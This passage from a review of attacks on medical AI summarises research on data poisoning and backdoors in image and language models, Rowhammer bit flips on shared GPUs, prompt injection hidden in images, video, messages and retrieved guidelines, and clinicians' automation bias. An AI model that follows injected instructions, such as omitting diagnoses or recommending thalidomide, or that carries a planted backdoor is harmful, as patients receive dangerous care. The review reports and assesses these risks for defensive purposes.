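The researchers used about eight weeks of records from six patients, and the attack's success varied widely between them. When the true level was low and the attacker aimed for the high range that applies after a meal, the attack worked in 28.0% of instances for one patient and 100% for another. Aiming for the lower threshold for a fasting patient worked in 72.4% and 100% of instances for the same two people. Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that models were harder to mislead for patients with a richer recorded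 history.

The Bluetooth flaw came from earlier research, and nobody exploited it on a real monitor for this study. The commercial product's model is secret, so the study used a similar published model instead. The attack also shows less of a weakness in the AI than the word "adversarial" implies. The attacker's false readings all had to be above the threshold for high glucose, so a prediction of high glucose was often reasonable. A doctor might have concluded the same from those numbers. Securing the link between sensor and phone would therefore help more than improving the model.

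### Poisoned training data and backdoors

An attacker plants a backdoor during training, whereas all of the attacks above alter the input to a finished model. The attacker adds training images that carry a trigger, such as a small mark in one corner, and labels them all with the same wrong diagnosis. The model learns to associate the mark with that diagnosis but otherwise learns normally, so ordinary test images don't reveal the fault.

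Gerhart and Iyangar tested a related attack, data poisoning without a trigger. They applied Nightshade, a tool that subtly changes images so that models trained on them learn the wrong thing, to photographs of skin lesions. The photographs covered five categories of lesion, one of them a skin cancer. The model trained on the poisoned images had lower precision (a larger share of its positive findings were wrong) and lower sensitivity than the one trained on clean images.

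Poisoning of this kind is easier to catch than a backdoor because the model does worse on ordinary test images, and a developer who keeps a clean test set can see the drop. The experiment doesn't show how well a trigger would work in a skin-lesion model. The defence figures from the same paper also don't show how to repair a poisoned model. The 58% for adversarial training, for example, refers to attacks on images given to a finished model.

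Elnawawy and colleagues consider attacks during training harder to carry out, because the attacker must corrupt many examples. They see hospital equipment as the exception, because one scanner or camera supplies data on many patients. An attacker who controlled it for long enough could poison a model that retrains on its images.

### Flipping bits in a shared graphics processor

Most large models run on graphics processors, which hold the model's weights in memory. Each bit in that memory is stored as a small electric charge, and the bits are arranged in rows. A program that rapidly and repeatedly reads one row can drain charge from a neighbouring row until a bit there flips from 0 to 1 or back. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to access.

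Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They produced only eight flips, but one was enough to ruin a model. In the 16-bit format they attacked, flipping a weight's most important exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, turning 0.01 into 655. Across five models that classify everyday photographs, average accuracy fell from 71.3% to about 0.1%. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect. The attackers could not choose which weight they hit, but they needed only about eight tries on average to destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy.

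A clinical model damaged this badly would probably fail loudly by returning obvious nonsense, though a product that only sends alerts might stop sending them. Checking the vendor's stored copy of the model would not reveal the fault, because that file would still be intact. Rerunning test scans on the affected server would reveal it immediately.

In *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the attackers used bit flips to gain control of all the memory on the graphics card. They then altered a single branch in the code of a mathematics library, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%, although the model's weights were unchanged. The demonstration showed only total failure, but an attacker with that much control could presumably introduce smaller errors that are harder to notice and more dangerous to patients.

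These attacks apply to a fairly narrow range of cloud set-ups. To damage another customer's model, the attacker must run programs on the same card, which is possible where a provider lets customers take turns on it. The card must also have a vulnerable type of memory. GPUHammer found no flips on the A100, a data-centre card with a different kind of memory. It also reports that two NVIDIA features block the attack on other customers' data. One divides a card's memory between users, and the other reserves whole cards for one customer.

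The main protection was error correction, which repairs one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detects two. NVIDIA urged customers to switch it on in July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Error correction slows AI programs by 3% to 10% on an A6000. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers offered affected cards with it switched off by default.

In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction was insufficient. The attack produced so many bit flips that several sometimes landed in the same block. On an A6000 with error correction on, it caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that the card corrupted further without raising an alarm. Each detected error shuts the card down until someone resets it, and these errors came about once an hour, so for a hospital the attack would mostly mean outages. But the one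 silent error was enough to give the attackers full control of the host computer.

Lin and colleagues found the weakness on four NVIDIA workstation cards (A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) and saw no bit flips on the newer cards or the data-centre memory they tested. NVIDIA issued a notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, summarises the current advice, which is that operators should keep error correction on but not rely on it alone, restrict which parts of the host's memory the card can reach, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each card. A driver update does not fully solve the problem. A hospital cannot check any of this itself, so it has to ask the vendor which cards its model runs on and whether other customers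 use them.

### From the laboratory to a hospital

None of these experiments attacked a clinical product in use, and most gave the attacker a lot of help. The strongest results on images require access to the model's weights, which a vendor keeps on its own servers. Gerhart and Iyangar note that an attacker can sometimes get around this by sending a cloud model many queries and training a copy on its answers. That would probably be difficult with a stroke-alert service, which accepts scans only from its customers and returns little information. The attacker would also need a way to change a patient's scan before the model receives it, which the experiments assume is available.

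The laboratory studies mostly leave out another obstacle, hospital image processing. Gabriel and Yusuf shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels before they calculated the attack, so the altered pixels went straight into the model. In a hospital, an altered scan may still be compressed and resized, and a product like ContaCT also removes the skull from the image. Any of these steps could weaken a finely calculated change. An attacker who knew the steps could allow for them, much as Finlayson and colleagues designed their patches to work at different angles and sizes. Finding out whether a given change survives requires testing the whole route from scanner to model.

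The experiments also counted wrong outputs, which harm a patient only if they change the patient's care. When the audited model classified a normal X-ray as pneumonia, the likely result in practice would have been an unnecessary prescription, or no change in treatment if a radiologist disagreed. The insulin software's recommendations are subject to fewer checks, because the software can send a dose directly to a pump, and the patient may be at home and asleep.

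## Laboratory attacks on medical language models

An attacker may need to write only a sentence to mislead a language model, whereas making an image classifier misread an X-ray usually requires calculating a change to thousands of pixels. When a doctor asks a language model to summarise a referral letter, the model receives the vendor's standing instructions, the doctor's request and the letter as one continuous text, and predicts a reply from all of it. A well-built database can store a patient's surname without running it as a command, but a language model has no such barrier. Developers train the model to give the vendor's instructions priority, and it usually does, but a sentence in the letter that reads like an instruction can still change the reply.

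Prompt injection exploits this weakness, and *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an October 2026 article, divides it into two forms. In a direct injection, the instruction is part of the user's own request, while in an indirect injection, it is in something the model reads for the user, such as a letter, a scan or a journal article. Hospitals accept letters and scans from outside clinics every day, so an attacker may not need to break into any system. An attacker can also act much earlier, by tampering with the text used to train a model.

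### False claims in the training data

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions or handles a particular task.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues studied poisoned training data. According to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data (one word in every 100,000) with medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

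In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a standard medical exam would expose a model poisoned through fine-tuning. They trained models on real patient notes paired with answers that discouraged vaccination, suggested dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary scans. After fine-tuning on clean answers, GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients and a dangerous drug combination for 0.5%. After fine-tuning on poisoned answers, it recommended vaccination for 20.4% and a dangerous drug combination for 60.2%.

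The researchers then tested GPT-4o models, one for each poisoned topic, on three widely used sets of medical questions. They compared each model with one trained on clean answers to the same task.

| Topic of the poisoned answers | MedQA: clean, poisoned | MedMCQA: clean, poisoned | PubMedQA: clean, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 81.9%, 78.9% | 73.6%, 69.9% | 64.3%, 62.3% |
| Drug combinations | 80.8%, 80.2% | 73.1%, 71.7% | 67.7%, 61.2% |
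| Diagnostic tests | 80.2%, 81.5% | 72.4%, 72.7% | 61.6%, 64.3% |

The poisoned vaccination model's score on MedMCQA and the poisoned drug model's score on PubMedQA both fell by about three times the statistical uncertainty or more, so Yang and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the clean and poisoned models performed at the same level. A hospital would still have missed these drops, because it would have had only the poisoned model's score. The drug model's 61.2% on PubMedQA would not have stood out, since one of the clean models scored 61.6%.

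Asking the vaccination model about vaccines would have exposed the fault quickly. A general exam is a poor way to detect such poisoning because it covers hundreds of topics and the poisoning affects only one. Even questions on the right topic would miss a backdoor unless they happened to contain the trigger.

### A fixed number of documents

Developers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more data. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 poisoned items in a dataset of 10,000, or 2.5%. In a dataset of a million, the attacker would need 25,000 items if the share matters, but still only 250, or 0.025%, if the number matters.

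Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. They pretrained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could offset the dilution.

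This experiment is a long way from producing a clinical error. Any doctor would notice a model that suddenly writes gibberish. A dangerous clinical backdoor would have to respond to some feature of the patient's record with a plausible wrong answer, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through before release. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

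Their fine-tuning experiments come closer to real harm, because the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Yang and colleagues found that their medical attacks grew stronger as the poisoned share rose, in some tasks up to about 75% of the examples. They reported results by share, so their experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number was responsible.

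The fixed number may also apply better to backdoors than to ordinary misinformation. An invented trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so adding clean text does little to contradict it. Accurate pages about a vaccine do contradict a false claim about it, so more clean text could well weaken the claim's effect. Souly and colleagues also did not train any image models. Their result therefore supports the threat analysis by Abtahi and colleagues, which describes a hypothetical lung-cancer model trained with 250 false images in a million, only by analogy.

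An attacker who can edit a finished model doesn't need poisoned documents. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to insert false biomedical facts. The tests covered 1,025 such facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that downloads a model from a public repository could receive one altered in this way.

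### Instructions hidden in images and video

Many current models accept images as well as text and can read words in an image. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used this to make models overlook cancer. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed and visually obvious tumours, and included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, photographs of melanoma and microscope slides. The researchers added an instruction to describe the organ as healthy, either in the written request, in the image itself or in the image before it. They ran 594 attacks on four models.

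| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These were general-purpose models, and the first column suggests that no hospital should have used them to look for cancer. The experiment is more useful for showing how little an attacker needs. Clusmann and colleagues had no access to the models' weights and did no calculations. Against GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny text that a person could easily overlook worked about as well as large, clear text. Faint text worked much less well on the two Claude models. The attacks still succeeded when the researchers told a second copy of the model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer.

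Large text would probably also survive the compression and resizing that might spoil a finely calculated pixel change. But a radiologist who opened the image would see the text, so the attacker has to trade reliability against concealment.

Surgical video gives an attacker more frames to alter. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips, with tasks such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a forgotten sponge. Without an attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 80%. False text in the request cut its accuracy to 45%. A false caption shown throughout the clip cut it to 50%, but one shown only near the start or the end left it above 70%. The other three models fell to between 16% and 26% with either the false text in the request or the full-length caption.

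In a closer analysis of ten clips with visible bleeding, a caption that denied the bleeding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood before giving a verdict. Under attack, the models often got these observations wrong too, so a surgeon who checked the written reasoning would have found support for the wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did occasionally warn that the caption didn't match the video.

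### Injected instructions in medical advice

The best-known test of injected text in medical advice is *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, by Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025). They wrote 12 conversations between a patient and a chatbot in which the attacker wanted the chatbot to recommend something unsuitable, ranging from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. For the milder recommendations, the injected text was adapted to the patient's situation. For the most dangerous ones, it cited invented studies and guidelines.

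Each of three small commercial models completed every conversation three times with the injection and three times without it. The injection succeeded in 102 of 108 trials (94.4%), while the models made an unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108 trials without it. It succeeded in every trial with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the bad advice persisted in 75 of 108 conversations.

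Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide conversation on larger models, five times each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times and Claude 4.5 Sonnet four times. Without the injection, none of them recommended it. Five attempts are too few to estimate a precise rate, since an attack that works 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about 5% of the time. The results still show that a large, recent model could make a catastrophic recommendation that it would normally avoid.

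In this second test, malicious code in the patient's browser added the hidden text before the message reached the model. An attacker with that much control could rewrite the chatbot's reply on the screen without manipulating the model. The result is therefore better evidence about the models than about what such malware could do. Injection is more useful to an attacker who can influence what the model reads but not what the patient sees, as with a referral letter.

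Omitting information can be as harmful as adding bad advice. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment on 50 real hospital discharge summaries that used hidden text to instruct the model to omit a disease. The resulting summaries were short and fluent, but the diagnoses, abnormal findings and medications were missing. A doctor who had never met the patient would have no reason to look for more.

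Newer models are still vulnerable, although attack success rates depend heavily on the test. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can search records and take actions as well as write text. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the medical tasks, attempts to extract unnecessary personal information were among the least successful attacks, but models readily accepted instructions to override a patient's allergy. This is probably because a demand for private data looks like an attack, while an order to give a drug despite a recorded allergy looks like a clinical decision, which doctors do sometimes make for good reasons.

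Recent tests outside medicine have found lower success rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of 40 general tasks for agents, injected text compromised 19.6% of attacked runs on average. *LivePI* (2026) found that attacks by email worked between 2% and 20% of the time depending on the model, but attacks through a group chat worked on every model tested. Lee and colleagues' 94.4% is a poor estimate of the risk in a typical hospital product because it comes from small, older models and from text placed directly in the patient's message. However, general tests may underestimate the risk from injections that look like ordinary clinical text. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) found that existing defences miss these injections, and that a model that has followed one usually rejects it when asked to check it against the patient's findings. The models evidently had the medical knowledge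 to spot the problem but didn't apply it unprompted.

### Tampering with the documents a model looks up

A language model's training data go out of date and don't include a hospital's own rules. Many clinical systems therefore search a library of guidelines or articles for passages relevant to the question and add them to the model's input. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes answers more current and easier to check, but anyone who can edit the library can change the answers without altering the model.

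*MPIB* (2026) provides 9,697 medical test cases covering direct injection and injection through retrieved documents. It scores severe clinical harm separately, which matters because a model can follow a planted instruction without endangering anyone.

The most detailed results come from *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, a February 2026 study in which 21 models had to tell an authentic medical guideline from a sham. The models chose the sham in 40.6% of 10,500 evaluations. If each choice was between two documents, as the figures suggest, guessing would have selected the sham half the time. The three models built to reason at length before answering picked the authentic guideline 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% for the others.

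The kind of tampering made a large difference. The models chose the sham in 61.7% of cases where a drug warning had been removed, which is worse than guessing. They chose it in 54.9% of cases with missing allergy information, 54.2% with incorrect doses, and 43.8% with an explicit injected instruction. Software that scans the library for hidden instructions would therefore miss the kind of tampering that fooled the models most often, because a guideline with a missing warning contains no such instruction and every sentence left in it could be true.

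The test was easier than ordinary use in one way, because the models had the authentic guideline for comparison, whereas a hospital's search might return only the altered copy. It was harder in another way, because a hospital can limit who edits its own guideline library. Comparing each document with the publisher's original would also expose a deleted warning without any AI. That works less well for systems that search the open web, where there may be no trusted original.

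### Whose results change

A person who misleads a chatbot in their own session poses a different risk from an outsider who changes another patient's care, even though the two may use very similar text. Suppose a patient tells a prescription-renewal service that new rules allow a triple dose of a painkiller, and the model agrees. If the service only gives advice, the patient has mostly misled themselves. If it can issue the prescription, the drugs could be sold or kill someone. In either case, the next patient starts a fresh session with the same standing instructions and gets a normal answer. The operator can limit the damage with ordinary checks outside the model, such as a fixed maximum dose or a pharmacist's approval.

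Sessions are no longer separate if the service saves what it wrote. A false dose in the patient's record may reach another hospital, where a different model reads it as medical history. The patient's deception then becomes an indirect injection, and the doctor who relies on the summary had no part in the original conversation.

An outside attacker needs a way to alter text that belongs to someone else, and the number of patients affected depends on the route. A doctored referral letter affects one patient. So does a malicious browser extension on a patient's phone, but on a doctor's workstation it could affect everyone the doctor looks up. An altered guideline reaches every patient whose question causes the model to retrieve it, and a poisoned model reaches every hospital that uses it.

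Success rates from one of these situations don't carry over directly to another. In the medical tests in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, instructions placed directly in the request generally worked better than instructions hidden in notes or search results. A user can write directly to the model, while an outsider usually has to rely on hidden instructions. The attacks with the highest success rates are therefore often the ones that reach the fewest patients. An outsider can make up for a lower rate by altering a document that the model reads often. An altered guideline that misleads the model one time in ten would affect 100 of every 1,000 patients for whom the system retrieves it.

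## Experiments on whether clinicians notice wrong AI output

If an attacker changes an AI result, the clinician who reviews it is often the only person who can still stop it from affecting the patient's care. The FDA relied on clinician review as a safeguard when it authorised stroke-alert software in 2018. But people often accept a machine's answer even when other evidence or their own judgement contradicts it. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation.

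Researchers test whether clinicians notice wrong AI output by giving them advice known to be wrong and counting how many follow it. The wrong advice in these experiments came from researchers or ordinary software errors, not from attackers. The results are still relevant to cyberattacks because a wrong answer looks the same on the screen whatever caused it.

### How often readers follow wrong advice

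Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which didn't exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the least experienced radiologists chose the correct score 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

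These figures compare correct advice with wrong advice, so the gap includes both the help from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice. A wrong score also doesn't always change the patient's care, since the two lowest BI-RADS scores for a completed examination both mean nothing looks malignant.

An experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan used subtler errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and wrongly revised their own decision in 33.9% of cases when they saw it afterwards. The researchers suggest that radiologists read each scan unaided first, but the small difference between the two figures only weakly supports this.

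Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, roughly halved both rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. The heatmap session came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The heatmaps may also have helped because the researchers altered only the recommendation, so a heatmap based on the AI's original analysis could contradict it. If an attacker altered the scan or the model instead, the heatmap would probably support the wrong answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

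Keeping a record of the AI's result also seems to affect how often radiologists follow wrong advice. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists the same wrong AI results in separate sessions, telling them in one that the results would stay in the patient's file and in another that they would be deleted. When the AI wrongly called a healthy patient's X-ray abnormal, the radiologists ordered an unnecessary scan 86.0% of the time if the result would be kept and 80.5% if it would be deleted. Deleting results could therefore reduce these errors, but a hospital needs those records to investigate a suspected attack.

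### False alarms and false reassurance

As with stroke alerts, a false alarm gives a clinician a reason to look again, but the AI's failure to flag a disease does not.

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested both kinds of error, missed cancers and false alarms, using the real mistakes of a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the British breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it at least six weeks later. The AI had missed 14 cancers and marked harmless areas on 14 normal mammograms. Bernstein and colleagues tested both kinds of error with invented AI advice. Five radiologists read 90 chest X-rays and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Four of the X-rays showed a lung cancer, but the invented advice called them normal.

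| AI error | Correct decisions without AI | Correct decisions with the wrong AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed breast cancer (Taib and colleagues) | 71% | 39% |
| False mark on a normal mammogram (Taib and colleagues) | 21% | 39% |
| Lung cancer called normal (Bernstein and colleagues) | 97.3% | 67.0–79.3% |
| Healthy chest called abnormal (Bernstein and colleagues) | 48.6% | 14.0–19.5% |

In both experiments, false reassurance made radiologists miss cancers they would otherwise have caught. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, especially for lung cancer, where five radiologists each read four X-rays, for only 20 readings per session. Bernstein and colleagues also cite an older mammography experiment that included cancers the software had missed. Readers found these cancers in 46% of readings without the software and 21% of readings with it.

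The results for false alarms conflict. Taib's readers did better on normal mammograms when the AI had marked them, possibly because many of the marks were weak. The product gave each marked area a suspicion score and displayed scores from 10 to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with a top score of 35. Six of the ten readers wanted further tests when they read it unaided, but only two did with the AI, so the low score may have reassured them. Bernstein's radiologists saw only the word "Abnormal", with a box around the suspicious area in one session, and many ordered a scan to be safe.

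Even when a false alarm misleads a radiologist, the next test often corrects the mistake. For example, a patient with healthy lungs has an unnecessary CT scan, which shows no tumour. But a patient whose cancer the AI missed may have no further test until symptoms appear.

Experience may protect readers better against the AI's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Taib's readers were also experienced, but the AI's failure to mark cancers still led them to miss some.

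Eye tracking showed that Taib's readers looked at those cancers only slightly differently with the AI. Their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with it and 0.47 without it. This difference seems too small to explain the whole fall in cancers found, so readers may have seen some of the missed tumours and judged them harmless.

### When there is nothing to review

The readers in these experiments had to open every image, but a specialist who uses stroke-alert software may open only the scans it flags. If the software misses a clot, that specialist doesn't see the scan and has no result to question.

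Poor performance can go unrecognised for a long time, as it did with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false. Staff could recognise false alerts by examining the patients, but they received no alert for the cases the model missed. To find out how many it missed, researchers had to compare its warnings with the records of thousands of patients. If an attacker made a good model perform this badly, bedside staff could have just as little evidence of the missed cases.

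A missing alert delays treatment even if the clinical team behaves exactly as it would without the software. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in four stroke centres, where automated clot detection combined with group messaging sped up treatment by about 11 minutes. At the rate the FDA cited in 2018, the average patient would lose about six and a half weeks of healthy life from a delay of that length.

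A vendor could return a message for every scan, including "no blockage suspected", so that a missing message would reveal an outage. But the mammography results suggest that a wrong "no blockage suspected" message could make a radiologist less likely to find the clot. A receipt that confirms only that the scan arrived might be safer, although it would not reveal tampering with the analysis.

### Wrong advice from language models

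Language models give diagnoses in fluent prose, and checking one can take nearly as much thought as diagnosing the case from scratch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

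Doctors who received the unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some wrong advice. If these averages cover all six cases and the wrong advice lowered accuracy only on the three altered ones, accuracy on those three fell by about 29 percentage points. The training didn't fully protect doctors from wrong advice, but it may have helped. The trial had no untrained group for comparison.

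Doctors also reject good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 American doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much harm when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that doctors struggle to tell good advice from bad, whatever its source.

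Doctors may copy less in real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a statistical test could not distinguish notes doctors wrote with the chatbot's help from those written without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. However, the researchers didn't plant errors in the chatbot's assessments, so the trial doesn't show how often doctors would catch them.

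### Recognising a fake image

A reviewer can correct a misread scan only if the scan is genuine. Mickael Tordjman and colleagues tested whether 17 radiologists in six countries could recognise X-rays made with ChatGPT. The radiologists first assessed 154 X-rays, half of them fake, without knowing the purpose of the study. When then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only seven mentioned AI-generated images, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

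After a warning, the radiologists correctly classified 75% of the X-rays as real or fake, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and didn't rise with years of experience, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026).

In a hospital, an attacker might insert one fake among thousands of real images, and a radiologist who saw only that one fake would be much less likely to spot a pattern. A general warning wouldn't solve the problem. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake and radiologists judged 75% of both real and fake ones correctly, they would wrongly suspect about 333 real X-rays for every fake they caught.

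How well people recognise fake images also depends on the method used to make them. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, 32 gastroenterologists recognised every image from one type of generator but only 22.7% of those from a diffusion model, the technology behind many current image generators. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, a study of tumours near the base of the brain, two specialists identified 19.3% of synthetic MRI images as synthetic. They also called 16.7% of the real images synthetic, so they did little better than chance.

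Most of these images were entirely synthetic, whereas the CT tampering experiment described earlier changed only a small part of a real scan, which leaves fewer clues. Tordjman's fake X-rays often had overly smooth bones and unnaturally symmetrical lungs, but a real scan with one added nodule would look natural almost everywhere.

### When reviewers do catch errors

Clinicians can be a useful safeguard. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. With AI and human first readers combined, they overturned 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%).

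The reviewers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong first reading if it came from the AI than from a person, mainly because they rejected more of the AI's false alarms. They also corrected more mistakes when they knew whether a person or an AI had made the first reading. On 13 occasions, however, this scepticism led them to reject a cancer that the AI had correctly marked.

The reviewers had advantages that a busy hospital may not provide. They knew the AI's accuracy, had seen a summary of its common mistakes, and had the task of checking someone else's work. Hospitals could give staff the same information and make second review a separate job. But even with these advantages, the reviewers missed most of the cancers that the first reader had missed, so a hospital would still need other ways to find silent failures, such as automated monitors.

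In ordinary use, the benefits of AI can far outweigh the harm from automation bias. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. The trial measured the benefit of a working system, so it did not test whether radiologists would notice a compromised one.

Radiologists might catch more or fewer AI errors in practice than in these experiments. At work they may have earlier scans, the patient's symptoms and a colleague to ask, all of which make an error easier to catch. They also have more reason to be careful with real patients. But they may be tired or rushed, and may have come to trust the AI after months of correct results. Cancer is also much rarer in screening than in these experiments, so a mammogram the AI leaves unmarked fits what radiologists already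 expect.

Critics often point out that the simulated AI made far more mistakes than a real product would. The one in Dratsch's study was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases. The results are therefore a poor guide to everyday harm, but a compromised system could easily make that many mistakes. An attacker could also choose errors that look plausible, or cause so few that clinicians never become suspicious.

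### Whether unaided skill declines

If clinicians notice a problem and switch the AI off, patients depend on how well they work without it. The main evidence that AI may weaken clinicians' ability to work unaided comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, while software marks possible polyps on live video from inside the bowel.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill, but differences in patients or season could also explain part of the fall.

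In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors shift their attention to other tasks when software reliably handles one. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software is absent or misleading. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they meant their study to generate hypotheses and that trials should test whether the effect is real.

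A larger trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each procedure. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of up to about 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, which is smaller than Budzyń's estimate of 31% for adenomas but would still matter to patients.

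*Reply to Henry and East* (2026), from the team behind a long-term colonoscopy study, likewise reports that performance without AI held up, but cautions that doctors used the AI for some procedures and not others throughout the study, which makes it hard to separate the effect of using AI from the skill doctors gained over time.

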